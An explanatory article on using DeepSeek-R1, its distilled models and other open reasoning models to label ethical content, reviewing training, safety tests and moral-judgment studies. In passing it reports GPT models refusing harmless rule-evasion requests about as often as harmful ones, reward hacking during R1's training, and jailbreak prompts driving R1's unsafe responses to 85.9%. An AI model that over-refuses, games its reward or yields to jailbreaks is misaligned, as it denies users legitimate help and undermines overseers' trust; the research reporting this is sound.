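# Using DeepSeek-R1 and other open reasoning models to judge and label ethical content

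## What DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models are, and what an ethical label claims

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes a long intermediate text in which it tries approaches, checks them and sometimes drops them. OpenAI's earlier o1 model also worked this way, but OpenAI did not publish its reasoning or training recipe. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, call R1 the first highly capable reasoning model to give users access to its reasoning. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The full model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek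 released six much smaller models alongside it, called distilled models, which were trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

People ask these models moral questions and also use them to attach ethical labels to text, for instance to mark each of ten thousand forum posts as describing an acceptable or a wrong act. How useful such a label is depends on where the model's moral verdicts come from and what the label is supposed to represent.

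### From prompt to label

Take a short post of the kind that turns up on advice forums:

> My neighbour pays me to walk her dog for an hour a day. Yesterday it poured, the dog wouldn't leave the porch, and I took him back inside after ten minutes. I kept the full fee and said nothing.

To label this post, a researcher writes a prompt containing the post, a question ("Did the writer do something wrong?") and the permitted answers. The model generates its response one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens generated so far, and a sampling rule picks one.

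R1's response has two parts: a reasoning trace inside a pair of tags, then a final answer, which the model generates with the whole trace as context. Marjanović and colleagues found that full R1's traces follow a regular course in which the model states the goal, breaks the problem down until it has an interim answer, and then goes back over that answer, often several times. The verdict is the moral judgment in the final answer, such as "wrong." A short program then searches the final answer for one of the permitted words and records it as the label.

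The recorded label may not match the model's verdict. A program that searches for "wrong" will also find it in "not wrong", and one that reads the trace by mistake may record a verdict that the model considered and later rejected. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model, that R1 is worse than existing models at structured output, so some responses may contain no permitted word. Sampling is also normally random, so a second run can produce a different verdict. It is hard to determine whether the trace shows the real grounds for the verdict.

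### What each stage of training rewarded

The model's choice between "wrong" and "acceptable" comes from what it learned in training, not from looking up a moral answer, so it helps to go through the training stages in order.

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. The company did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it noticed that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. Text on this scale must include a great deal of moral discussion, such as advice columns, sermons, court reports and family quarrels. DeepSeek does not describe any attempt to select text for moral instruction. Since the company has not released the training data, outsiders cannot check which moral views dominate it.

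The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training shifts the model towards the answers that score well. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, draws a group of 16 answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

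Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Fixed rules set the rewards by checking whether the final number matched the reference, whether the code passed its tests, and whether the reasoning sat inside its tags. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. Training raised the resulting model, R1-Zero, from a score of 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

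According to DeepSeek's description, this stage had no moral content. The questions covered mathematics, programming, natural science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine, and a moral judgment about the dog-walker's silence would be much harder to score. This matters when reading R1's traces on moral cases, because the habit of stopping, doubting and checking again took hold by leading to right answers in algebra and code. Whether it also helps on questions without an answer key has to be tested.

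R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it (continued its training on chosen examples) on a few thousand samples of tidied reasoning. R1-Zero generated the original samples, a filter kept those with correct answers and a readable format, DeepSeek-V3 (the chat model built on the same base) rewrote them, and human annotators shaped the style and verified the output. DeepSeek had the tidied reasoning written in the first person because users find that more engaging. When a trace expresses worry in the first person about being fair to both neighbours, that voice is the result of a product decision. DeepSeek warns that the style may draw "unwarranted trust" and that the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect its own engineering.

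A second round of reinforcement learning followed, again on checkable tasks, with an added reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate training data, sampling several responses to each reasoning prompt and keeping the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them reused from V3's training set. The full set had 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science, 10,395 in logic and 177,812 under "general". Mathematics and code make up about three quarters of the total. The general part includes open-ended questions and role play, so it may well contain some ethics, but DeepSeek reports no such category. DeepSeek then started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set.

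Only the last stage of training included a documented reward for anything close to ethics. This stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and for the final 400 DeepSeek added general prompts and two reward models, which are trained to score responses. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under DeepSeek's guidelines, and it scored the trace as well as the final answer. DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training against the helpfulness model led to reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

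The safety model had to distinguish a response that explains how to build a bomb from one that declines, which does not require deciding whether somebody in a story behaved badly. DeepSeek also describes no training stage that graded moral verdicts against a set of correct answers. R1's verdicts on everyday cases must therefore come from the web text, the general samples and whatever carries over from the helpfulness and safety rewards.

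### The distilled models and their parents

DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the same 800,000 samples for two to three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

DeepSeek describes these samples as generated with R1, and most people repeat the description. The data section of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper is more exact. The reasoning samples came from the checkpoint that existed before the final stage, and the general ones drew on V3. So the traces that the distilled models learned to imitate predate R1's safety reward. Any caution that a distilled model shows has to come from the general samples or from its parent, and the parents differ a good deal:

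| Distilled model | Parent | Kind of parent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mathematics base model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics base model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | general base model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | general base model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | general base model |
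| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct model |

A base model has learned to continue text, while an instruct model has also been tuned for conversation and safety. Five of the six models that the distilled versions were built from are base models, and two of those five specialise in mathematics.

This makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing a distilled model with an instruct model of the same size. If a study finds that R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reach different moral verdicts, the difference could come from the DeepSeek samples used to train the first or from Meta's chat and safety tuning of the second, since the two share only a base model. The comparison is harder still for the 7B Qwen model, which was built on a math model that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not built on. Only at 70 billion parameters can a researcher compare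 an instruct model before and after DeepSeek's fine-tuning, and even there about a fifth of the fine-tuning samples were general ones rather than reasoning exercises.

DeepSeek's published scores for the distilled models cover mathematics, science questions and programming, so they are no evidence about moral judgement. The 1.5B model gets an impressive 83.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where OpenAI's GPT-4o gets 74.6%.

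### DeepSeek's own safety assessment

DeepSeek tested full R1 for safety with 1,120 questions it wrote, half in Chinese and half in English, across 28 subcategories. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample its classifications matched human judgement more than 95% of the time. One part of the test, "Moral and Ethical Issues", has 160 questions about family, marriage, school and professional life, with 20 per subcategory in each language.

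DeepSeek ran R1 with and without the filter on its online service. The filter first checks the user's message for listed keywords. If it finds one, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of safety standards, and the service can then retract the response. For the last column, DeepSeek asked the same questions with added jailbreak instructions, which are designed to get past a model's safety training.

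| Unsafe responses (%) | Ethics questions | All questions | All questions with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 16.9 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with filter | 6.9 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 13.1 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 3.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 18.8 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 10.7 | 26.2 |

Anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without DeepSeek's safety filter. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe responses to 28.9% of the questions on illegal behaviour, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. Ethics was R1's best category, but of the other models tested, only GPT-4o did worse on it. DeepSeek's claim that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on moral issues and illegal behaviour therefore overstates the results. On six public safety benchmarks, R1 without the filter averaged 85.9 out of 100, compared with 91.5 for V3. The gap comes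 from one benchmark, HarmBench, where R1 lost points partly for writing out copyrighted song lyrics on request. Marjanović and colleagues independently found that R1 was also more prone to harmful output than V3 in their tests.

The safety results have little direct bearing on labelling. An "unsafe" response in this test is a bad answer to a risky question, and a model could avoid all of those and still misjudge the dog-walker. The refusal rates are more useful in practice. R1 alone refused 0.6% of the ethics questions, or one in 160, while R1 behind the filter refused 13.1%. Each refusal leaves a post unlabelled, and because the filter reacts to keywords, the missing labels would be concentrated in posts on sensitive subjects.

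### An old model with fixed weights

R1 is now old compared with DeepSeek's latest models. Its May 2025 update, R1-0528, is a separate model, and studies should name it as such. In December 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released V3.2, a single open model that can work with or without a reasoning trace. DeepSeek (2026) released an open preview of V4 in April 2026, and DeepSeek (2026) launched the finished V4-Pro in August. According to Mint's *DeepSeek is back*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, and users can run either one without reasoning or at one of two reasoning levels.

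Researchers still use DeepSeek-R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models use computation when answering, describes R1 and its distilled models in detail. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) ran R1-0528 alongside GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

One good reason to stay with an old open model is that a downloaded copy doesn't change. A downloaded copy of R1 has the same weights the model had in January 2025. Hosted models do change, sometimes under the same name. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that on 31 July the company put a new version of V4-Flash behind an unchanged model name. DeepSeek first offered R1 to programmers under the name "deepseek-reasoner". ChangeRadar's *DeepSeek*, a page that tracks such changes, lists that name as deprecated since 24 July and redirected to V4-Flash. Someone who labelled half a collection in early July and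 the rest in August could have used two different models without changing their code.

### Three things a label can claim

Suppose the model, the prompt and the program all work, and the spreadsheet now has "wrong" next to the dog-walker's post. That label can have at least three targets, depending on whose judgment or what standard it is meant to match.

An ethical label may predict what a stated population thinks. Suppose that in a survey of 100 dog owners, 71 call the writer's conduct wrong. The correct label is then "wrong, 71%", or just "wrong" if the researcher keeps only the majority view. Such a label can be accurate even when the researcher finds the opinions it predicts appalling. It also needs a named population, because a survey of 100 professional dog-walkers might well give the opposite result.

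A label may also apply a written rule. Suppose a forum's moderators mark a post as "deception" if its author reports telling somebody something false. The writer told the neighbour nothing, so the correct label is "no deception", whatever the 71 dog owners think. DeepSeek's filter also labels by rule. V3 receives a prompt with eleven numbered standards and must return a detailed analysis, followed by the numbers of the standards that a response violates, or −1 if it violates none. The main advantage of such labels is that anyone can check them against the wording of the rule. This is harder when the rule is itself moral. One of DeepSeek's standards forbids "unethical practices", and its wording doesn't settle which practices count. A model that applies it has to rely on common opinion or moral argument, so the label no longer depends only on what the rule says.

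The remaining target is a morally defensible answer. A careful judge would probably say that cutting the walk short was fine, since the dog did not want to go, but that keeping the whole fee without telling the neighbour was not, since it was her money and she would have wanted to know. The label would then be "mixed", or a longer description if the spreadsheet allows one.

So one post has three labels, and none of them is wrong. The survey label would be wrong if only 40 owners had objected, the rule label if the writer had told the neighbour that the dog had a lovely long walk, and the defensible label if its argument ignored the money or contradicted itself. Researchers introduce errors when they ask the model for one kind of label and score it against another. For example, if they ask what is right but take the answer key from a poll, a well-argued minority view counts as a mistake.

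The third target, the defensible answer, is the hardest to define, and not everyone will agree that it exists. The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a modest version in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. He asks whether an answer is reasonable, by which he means well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. This is sensible, but what counts as acceptable depends on the society, so the defensible answer still depends partly on people's opinions.

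In *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each case, and two human experts judged whether responses from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and R1-0528 met them. The experts agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). This measures their agreement on whether responses met the criteria, not on whether the criteria were right. According to Lazar, the best models score 60 to 70% on this benchmark. He and Menghang Zhu objected that a score of 60% can't be interpreted without a human score for comparison. When Lazar and Zhu had models write the criteria, using the same instructions the philosophers had received, the models scored as high as 89%. Removing ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria also raised the models' original scores.

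In practice, too, the answer that follows the rules is not always the defensible one. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali collected cases in which a user wants help getting around an unjust, illegitimate or absurd rule and helping would harm nobody. For comparison, they added cases where refusal would clearly be justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both. xAI's Grok helped in both, including with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at distinguishing the two kinds of case. A labeller that behaved like the GPT models would be good at judging whether something breaks a rule but bad at judging whether breaking that rule is wrong.

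### Consistency and correctness

Most of what researchers can easily measure about a moral labeller concerns its consistency, and people can read too much into a good result. Lazar calls a model consistent if the same input gives the same output, robust if the output stays the same after a morally irrelevant change to the input, and coherent if its judgements on relevantly different cases fit together.

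None of these needs an answer key. In one study, Lazar's group took statements with a feature that could vary by degree and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most choiceworthy. A model then chose between each version and an unrelated statement 20 times, and no one had to decide which of the two was better. If the model's preferences are consistent, it should choose the more choiceworthy versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, and GLM 4.5 Base, a model without chat tuning, scored 10%.

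A labeller can pass every consistency test and still be wrong about everything. If a model calls the dog-walker's conduct acceptable in 100 runs out of 100, under every rewording, it is perfectly consistent but misreports the majority view of dog owners every time. Inconsistency does limit accuracy when the target has a single correct value, because two runs that disagree cannot both be right. A model that answers "wrong" in 7 runs out of 10 and "acceptable" in the other 3 is right in either 70% or 30% of them, so its accuracy is at most 70%. We cannot tell from the runs alone which figure is correct, because that depends on the target.

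## Choosing a model: what reasoning and distillation do to moral verdicts

Open models differ a great deal in size and price. Full R1 needs a server with many GPUs or a hosting company, while smaller models need much less. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, ran models of up to 13 billion parameters on a single 40-gigabyte A100 GPU and models of about 70 billion on four. Those sizes cover the distilled models and the instruct models that compete with them. An instruct model writes no long trace, so it can return a label after a few tokens. Newer open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 let the user turn the trace on or off. OpenAI and others have also built open reasoning models specifically to apply a written policy to a text.

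Paying for a long reasoning trace makes sense if it changes the verdict and brings it closer to the target. Researchers have measured how often verdicts change, but it is much less clear whether the changes are improvements. On one kind of label, a small distilled model did worse than an ordinary instruct model.

### Trolley cases with and without a long trace

Samway and colleagues tested full R1 and two of its distilled models on 640 short dilemmas, using a method they call MoralLens. In each dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed and the car will kill one of two groups of one to five people. The model has to choose which group to save. The people vary in gender, age, social status and fitness, so a case might set a boy against an elderly man or five criminals against one doctor. Each model answered every case five times.

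One of the study's two measures is utility, the number of extra people the model saved divided by the number it could have saved. It uses only cases in which the groups differ in size. A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, one that always saves the smaller group scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores about 0.5.

The other measure, CDGap, describes the reasons a model gives. The researchers read about 100 responses and drew up a list of 16 rationales. They classed eight as consequentialist (judging acts by their outcomes), such as "max number of lives," and eight as deontological (judging acts by rules and duties), such as "egalitarianism." Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified the rationales in each piece of reasoning. CDGap is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, so a model with 60% consequentialist and 40% deontological rationales scores +0.20.

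Samway and colleagues paired each of six reasoning models with the most similar non-reasoning model they could find. QwQ 32B is an Alibaba reasoning model, and the two Qwen 3 models can run with reasoning on or off.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Utility | CDGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
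| DeepSeek-V3 | full R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | −0.09 → 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off | same model, reasoning on | 0.95 → 1.00 | −0.23 → −0.01 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B, reasoning off | same model, reasoning on | 0.92 → 0.94 | −0.04 → 0.13 |

All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their partners, and all but full R1 gave more consequentialist reasons. Full R1's verdicts also barely differ from V3's. Both average differences are only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043 for utility and 0.041 for CDGap), and they come from a small sample of six pairs.

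Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may give reasoning models a stronger grasp of numerical trade-offs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled models show the largest jumps in the table, and DeepSeek trained them without reinforcement learning. If the habit of counting lives comes from reinforcement learning, the distilled models must have learned it by imitating the reasoning traces of a model that had it.

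These scores can't show whether reasoning helps small models more than DeepSeek's largest ones, because the largest had little room to improve. V3 already scored 0.94, which left R1 at most 0.06 to gain, while Llama 3.1 8B had room to gain up to 0.42.

The 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B also needs careful interpretation, because it is close to chance. A model that always answered "A" would score about 0.5 on utility even with no preference for the larger group, provided that group appeared equally often in each position. Samway and colleagues showed the cases in both orders and found that models with high utility also kept the same choice when the order was swapped. The rise from 0.58 to 0.87 may therefore reflect a drop in response bias, the effect of the options' order or naming on the answer, more than a new moral outlook. Lower response bias would make the model a better labeller, arguably more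 so than a new moral outlook would.

### What the pairs cannot separate

Samway and colleagues asked the ordinary models to write out their thinking step by step before choosing, but asked the reasoning models only for a choice. Both kinds of model therefore reasoned, and the table compares the long reasoning that one kind learned in training with the short reasoning that the prompt requested from the other.

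The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, was also higher for the ordinary models (1.0) than for the reasoning models (0.6). More random picks push a model's utility towards 0.5, so this difference could explain part of the gap.

In both Llama pairs, the distilled model was also built from a different model than the one it is compared with. The 8B models differ in Meta's chat tuning as well as in DeepSeek's fine-tuning. DeepSeek built the larger distilled model on Llama 3.3, so the rise from 0.74 to 0.99 includes the effect of whatever Meta changed between 3.1 and 3.3. Llama 3.3 70B would have been a closer comparison, and Samway and colleagues ran it elsewhere in the same study. Only the two Qwen 3 pairs hold the weights fixed, and they gained 0.02 and 0.05 from high starting points.

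A different comparison in the study gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning before deciding. The researchers also tested a version of the prompt that asked for the decision before the reasons. Averaged across models, utility was 0.64 when the decision came first and 0.79 when the reasons came first. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, and the prompts were nearly identical. The researchers renamed the "Scratchpad" heading "Reasoning" in the decision-first version because models kept filling in the scratchpad first, despite the instructions. Responses in the study averaged only 136 words, so an instruct model that writes a paragraph before it answers may provide much of the benefit of a reasoning model with far fewer tokens.

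The CDGap figures are less trustworthy than the utility figures. One graduate student annotated 64 responses and another annotated eight to check Gemini's classifications, which matched the annotations fairly well. But those responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, whose scratchpads are tidier than R1's. R1's traces are longer and contain considerations that R1 later drops, so the agreement may not hold for R1.

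Neither measure tests whether a verdict is right. Predicting public opinion would require knowing how many people would save five criminals over one doctor, and a utility of 0.99 is an error if the public would not. Forum moderators have no rules about runaway cars, so these dilemmas don't test whether a model can apply their rules. The results do show that replacing Llama 3.1 8B with its distilled version can change many verdicts, which is a good reason never to mix the two models' labels in one dataset.

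### Switching the trace on and off in one model

Models with a reasoning switch avoid the problem of mismatched parent models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five such models on 100 moral scenarios, with the reasoning trace off ("instant") and on ("thinking"), and collected three answers per scenario from each model in each mode. The scenarios included trolley problems, cases about loyalty and purity, and current disputes such as predictive policing. Every prompt asked for a verdict, then a confidence rating, then an ethical framework from a list of six (utilitarian, deontological and so on), and finally a few sentences of reasoning, so in instant mode the models gave their verdicts before writing any reasoning.

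Madur took the majority verdict in each mode and counted the scenarios in which it changed.

| Model | Mean reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Named framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the closest of these models to R1, but it is a later model and its results may not apply to R1. Its majority verdict changed in 8 of 100 scenarios (95% interval 3% to 14%). Some verdicts would change even without switching setups, since the three answers to the same scenario disagreed in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the setup. The 1% change for Claude and Gemini is indistinguishable from this noise, while the 8% for V3.1 probably exceeds it, though not by much.

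Every model changed the ethical framework it named more often than it changed its verdict. V3.1 changed its framework in 19 scenarios, more than twice as often as its verdict. Framework labels would therefore be less stable than verdict labels. Madur advises against treating the named framework as a reliable sign of how the model reached its answer, which seems right.

The study also measured agreement among the five models using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Over all 100 scenarios, alpha was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. These high values largely reflect the 79 scenarios on which all five models gave the same instant verdict. On the other 21, alpha was 0.08, close to chance. These were mostly cases that philosophers also dispute, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, harmless breaches of taboo, and torture to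 find a bomb.

Thinking mode raised alpha on the 21 disputed scenarios to 0.23, and the average number of model pairs that agreed on a scenario rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur presents this only as a hint, because the interval for the change in alpha includes zero and the more favorable test would not be significant after correction for the number of tests in the paper. Madur also picked these scenarios because the instant answers disagreed, and scenarios picked that way will tend to show more agreement on any rerun. Likewise, some of the 79 unanimous scenarios should lose their unanimity, and four did. A second full set of instant answers would show how much of the improvement comes from the selection.

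V3.1 was also more consistent in thinking mode. Madur wrote ten cases in three versions each, changing only details such as a person's nationality, religion or age. V3.1's verdict varied with those details in three of the ten cases in instant mode and in one in thinking mode. That is encouraging, but the difference is only two cases.

The study has other limits. Madur, an independent researcher working alone, wrote all 100 scenarios in English, and no panel of ethicists checked them. The famous trolley cases are almost certainly in every model's training data, so agreement on them may come from recall. "Thinking" ranges from 33 to 2,639 tokens, so differences between rows of the table reflect both whether thinking was switched on and how much reasoning followed. The scenarios have no answer key, so nobody can say how many of V3.1's eight changes were improvements.

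Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of the tokens needed. At 912 reasoning tokens per post, V3.1 would use about 9 million to judge 10,000 posts. If reasoning changed 8% of the verdicts, that would be about 11,400 tokens per changed label, and the user wouldn't know whether the changes were improvements. Posts from an advice forum are unlikely to be disputed at the same rate as Madur's scenarios, so running both modes on a few hundred real posts would give a much better estimate. The posts on which the two modes disagree are also the obvious ones to send to a human.

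### When a small distilled model labels values

Many researchers want to know which moral values a text involves, rather than get a verdict. For instance, they may ask whether a comment about a strike appeals to fairness or to loyalty. Psychologists who use Moral Foundations Theory sort such appeals into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A comment can involve several foundations or none, and the label doesn't indicate whether the writer is right. The target for these labels is closest to a written rule, because annotators work from definitions of the foundations.

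*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B on this task with 17,886 Reddit comments that trained annotators had labelled. The prompt named the five foundations and asked the model to fill in a 1 or a 0 for each in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. The paper scored the models by AUC (area under the curve). The AUC for fairness, for example, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a comment the annotators marked for fairness than to one they didn't. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

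| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The distilled model came last on every foundation and never scored far above guessing, but its scores are not a sound measure of how well it recognises moral values. To get the scores needed for AUC, the researchers compared the probabilities of 1 and 0 at the point in the JSON where the model wrote one of those digits. The distilled model frequently wrote free text instead of JSON, which left no such digit to examine. Chen and colleagues think this weakness in following instructions probably explains much of the low result.

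The output limit may have made things worse. Chen and colleagues list a limit of 512 tokens for their Llama 3.1 models and no separate limit for the distilled one. If the same limit applied, it would have cut off many responses before the trace ended and the answer began, and what remained would have looked exactly like free-text paragraphs. This is a guess, but the fault is common and easy to check for. A response was cut off if it has the tag that opens the trace but not the one that closes it.

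Chen and colleagues also have evidence that reasoning may not help much here, even when the model follows the format. When they told GPT-4o-mini to explain each label before giving it, it scored significantly lower than with the other prompts they tried. They suggest that spotting a moral value in a text may not need analysis. GPT-4o-mini is an instruct model, and its explanations were about a sentence per label, so the result is little direct evidence about R1, but it is a reason not to assume that a reasoning trace helps with every kind of ethical label.

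Format failures deserve attention with any model, because the usual remedy, retrying, hides them. When a response in Samway and colleagues' study was a refusal or broke the format, the program asked again, up to ten times. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, and many apparent refusals turned out to be formatting errors. Retrying replaces a failed response with the first verdict in the correct format. If a model breaks format more often on contested posts, the labels for those posts come from an unusual subset of its answers. It is safer to record the number of attempts for each post and compare failure rates across labels.

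The simplest precaution with a small distilled model is to let it write its trace freely and finish with a one-word answer, which an instruct model or a short program can then convert to JSON. The researcher should also set the output limit high enough to fit the longest trace from a pilot run.

### Open models built to apply a written policy

Some models are designed to classify content under a written rule, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), which comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes both as open-weight reasoning models that classify content under a policy. The user writes the policy into the prompt. An example prompt for the 20B version in *CourtGuard* (2026) lists violating content (label 1) and allowed content (label 0) under each heading. For instance, medical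 advice without a disclaimer is a violation, and general educational information is allowed. A moderator could write the forum's deception rule the same way, with false statements under label 1 and silence under label 0.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well models carry out such policies. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policy has about 16 separate rules. The next has about 29, including exceptions and conditions that let one rule cancel another. The hardest has about 33 rules that use invented concepts, which the model has to learn from the policy itself. Models had to name every rule that the chatbot broke. In one test, the models read the whole policy at once. In the other, they judged one rule at a time and were given the relevant parts of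 the policy. The figures show the percentage of cases in which a model found exactly the right set of rules.

| Model | Whole policy: separate rules | Whole policy: exceptions | Whole policy: invented concepts | One at a time: separate rules | One at a time: exceptions | One at a time: invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 | – | – | – |
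| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |

These numbers look bad partly because the measure is strict. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only about 52% of the time. Some of the misses may also come from errors in the answer key, which other language models set by majority vote. Human experts checked a sample of the key and agreed with more than 90% of it.

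The larger gpt-oss-safeguard copes tolerably with a list of separate rules, but its score drops from 38.6% to 2.0% once the rules interact. That drop matters more than the level of either score. When the model judges one rule at a time, its score recovers to 42.3%, but somebody has to work out which exceptions belong to which rule, and a policy of 29 rules takes 29 requests per text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro handles the whole policy far better and nearly matches GPT-5.5, and Zhang and colleagues report that it cost much less to run than the most expensive models. However, it refused 6.1% of cases, and the scores exclude refusals.

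Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with low and very high reasoning effort. The extra reasoning made little difference on separate rules. On a more lenient matching score, it added 5.5 points when the policy had exceptions and 14.5 when it had invented concepts. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, but the pattern is plausible for open models too, because applying a policy full of exceptions takes intermediate steps, while answering a question like "Did the author report telling a lie?" takes hardly any.

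The advice to judge rules separately conflicts with what Chen and colleagues found for moral foundations. GPT-4o-mini did better when one prompt asked for all five labels than when each label had its own prompt. They attribute this to the labels tending to occur together, so that knowing one helps with the next. Safety rules with exceptions also depend on each other, but the difficulty there is finding the relevant ones in a long document. The better arrangement probably depends on the length of the list and on the model, and testing both on a hundred posts takes little effort.

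*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real posts with human labels. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its moderation policy, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.81). They then gave the policy to several models, including the open Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. On 1,000 random posts, both open models had an F1 of 0.52. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's flags that are right, with recall, the share of violations it finds. Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60, GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22.

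The researchers considered 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe. Gemma 4's F1 of 0.52 means it found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 others. Anyone looking for a rare kind of wrongdoing in ordinary posts should expect similar results, with more than half the flags mistaken. Every model scored 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were violations. Test sets that contain mostly violations will therefore make a labeller look much better than it will be in use.

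The wording of the policy also mattered. Compared with a bare list of labels, detailed rules about what counts and what is exempt roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Even with the full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed systematically about rudeness, one of the few labels on Bluesky's list that calls for anything like a moral judgment. Qwen3.5 often labeled posts safe that Gemma 4 labeled rude. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for supporting passages, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions to it. The policy didn't settle these cases, so the label depended on which model was used.

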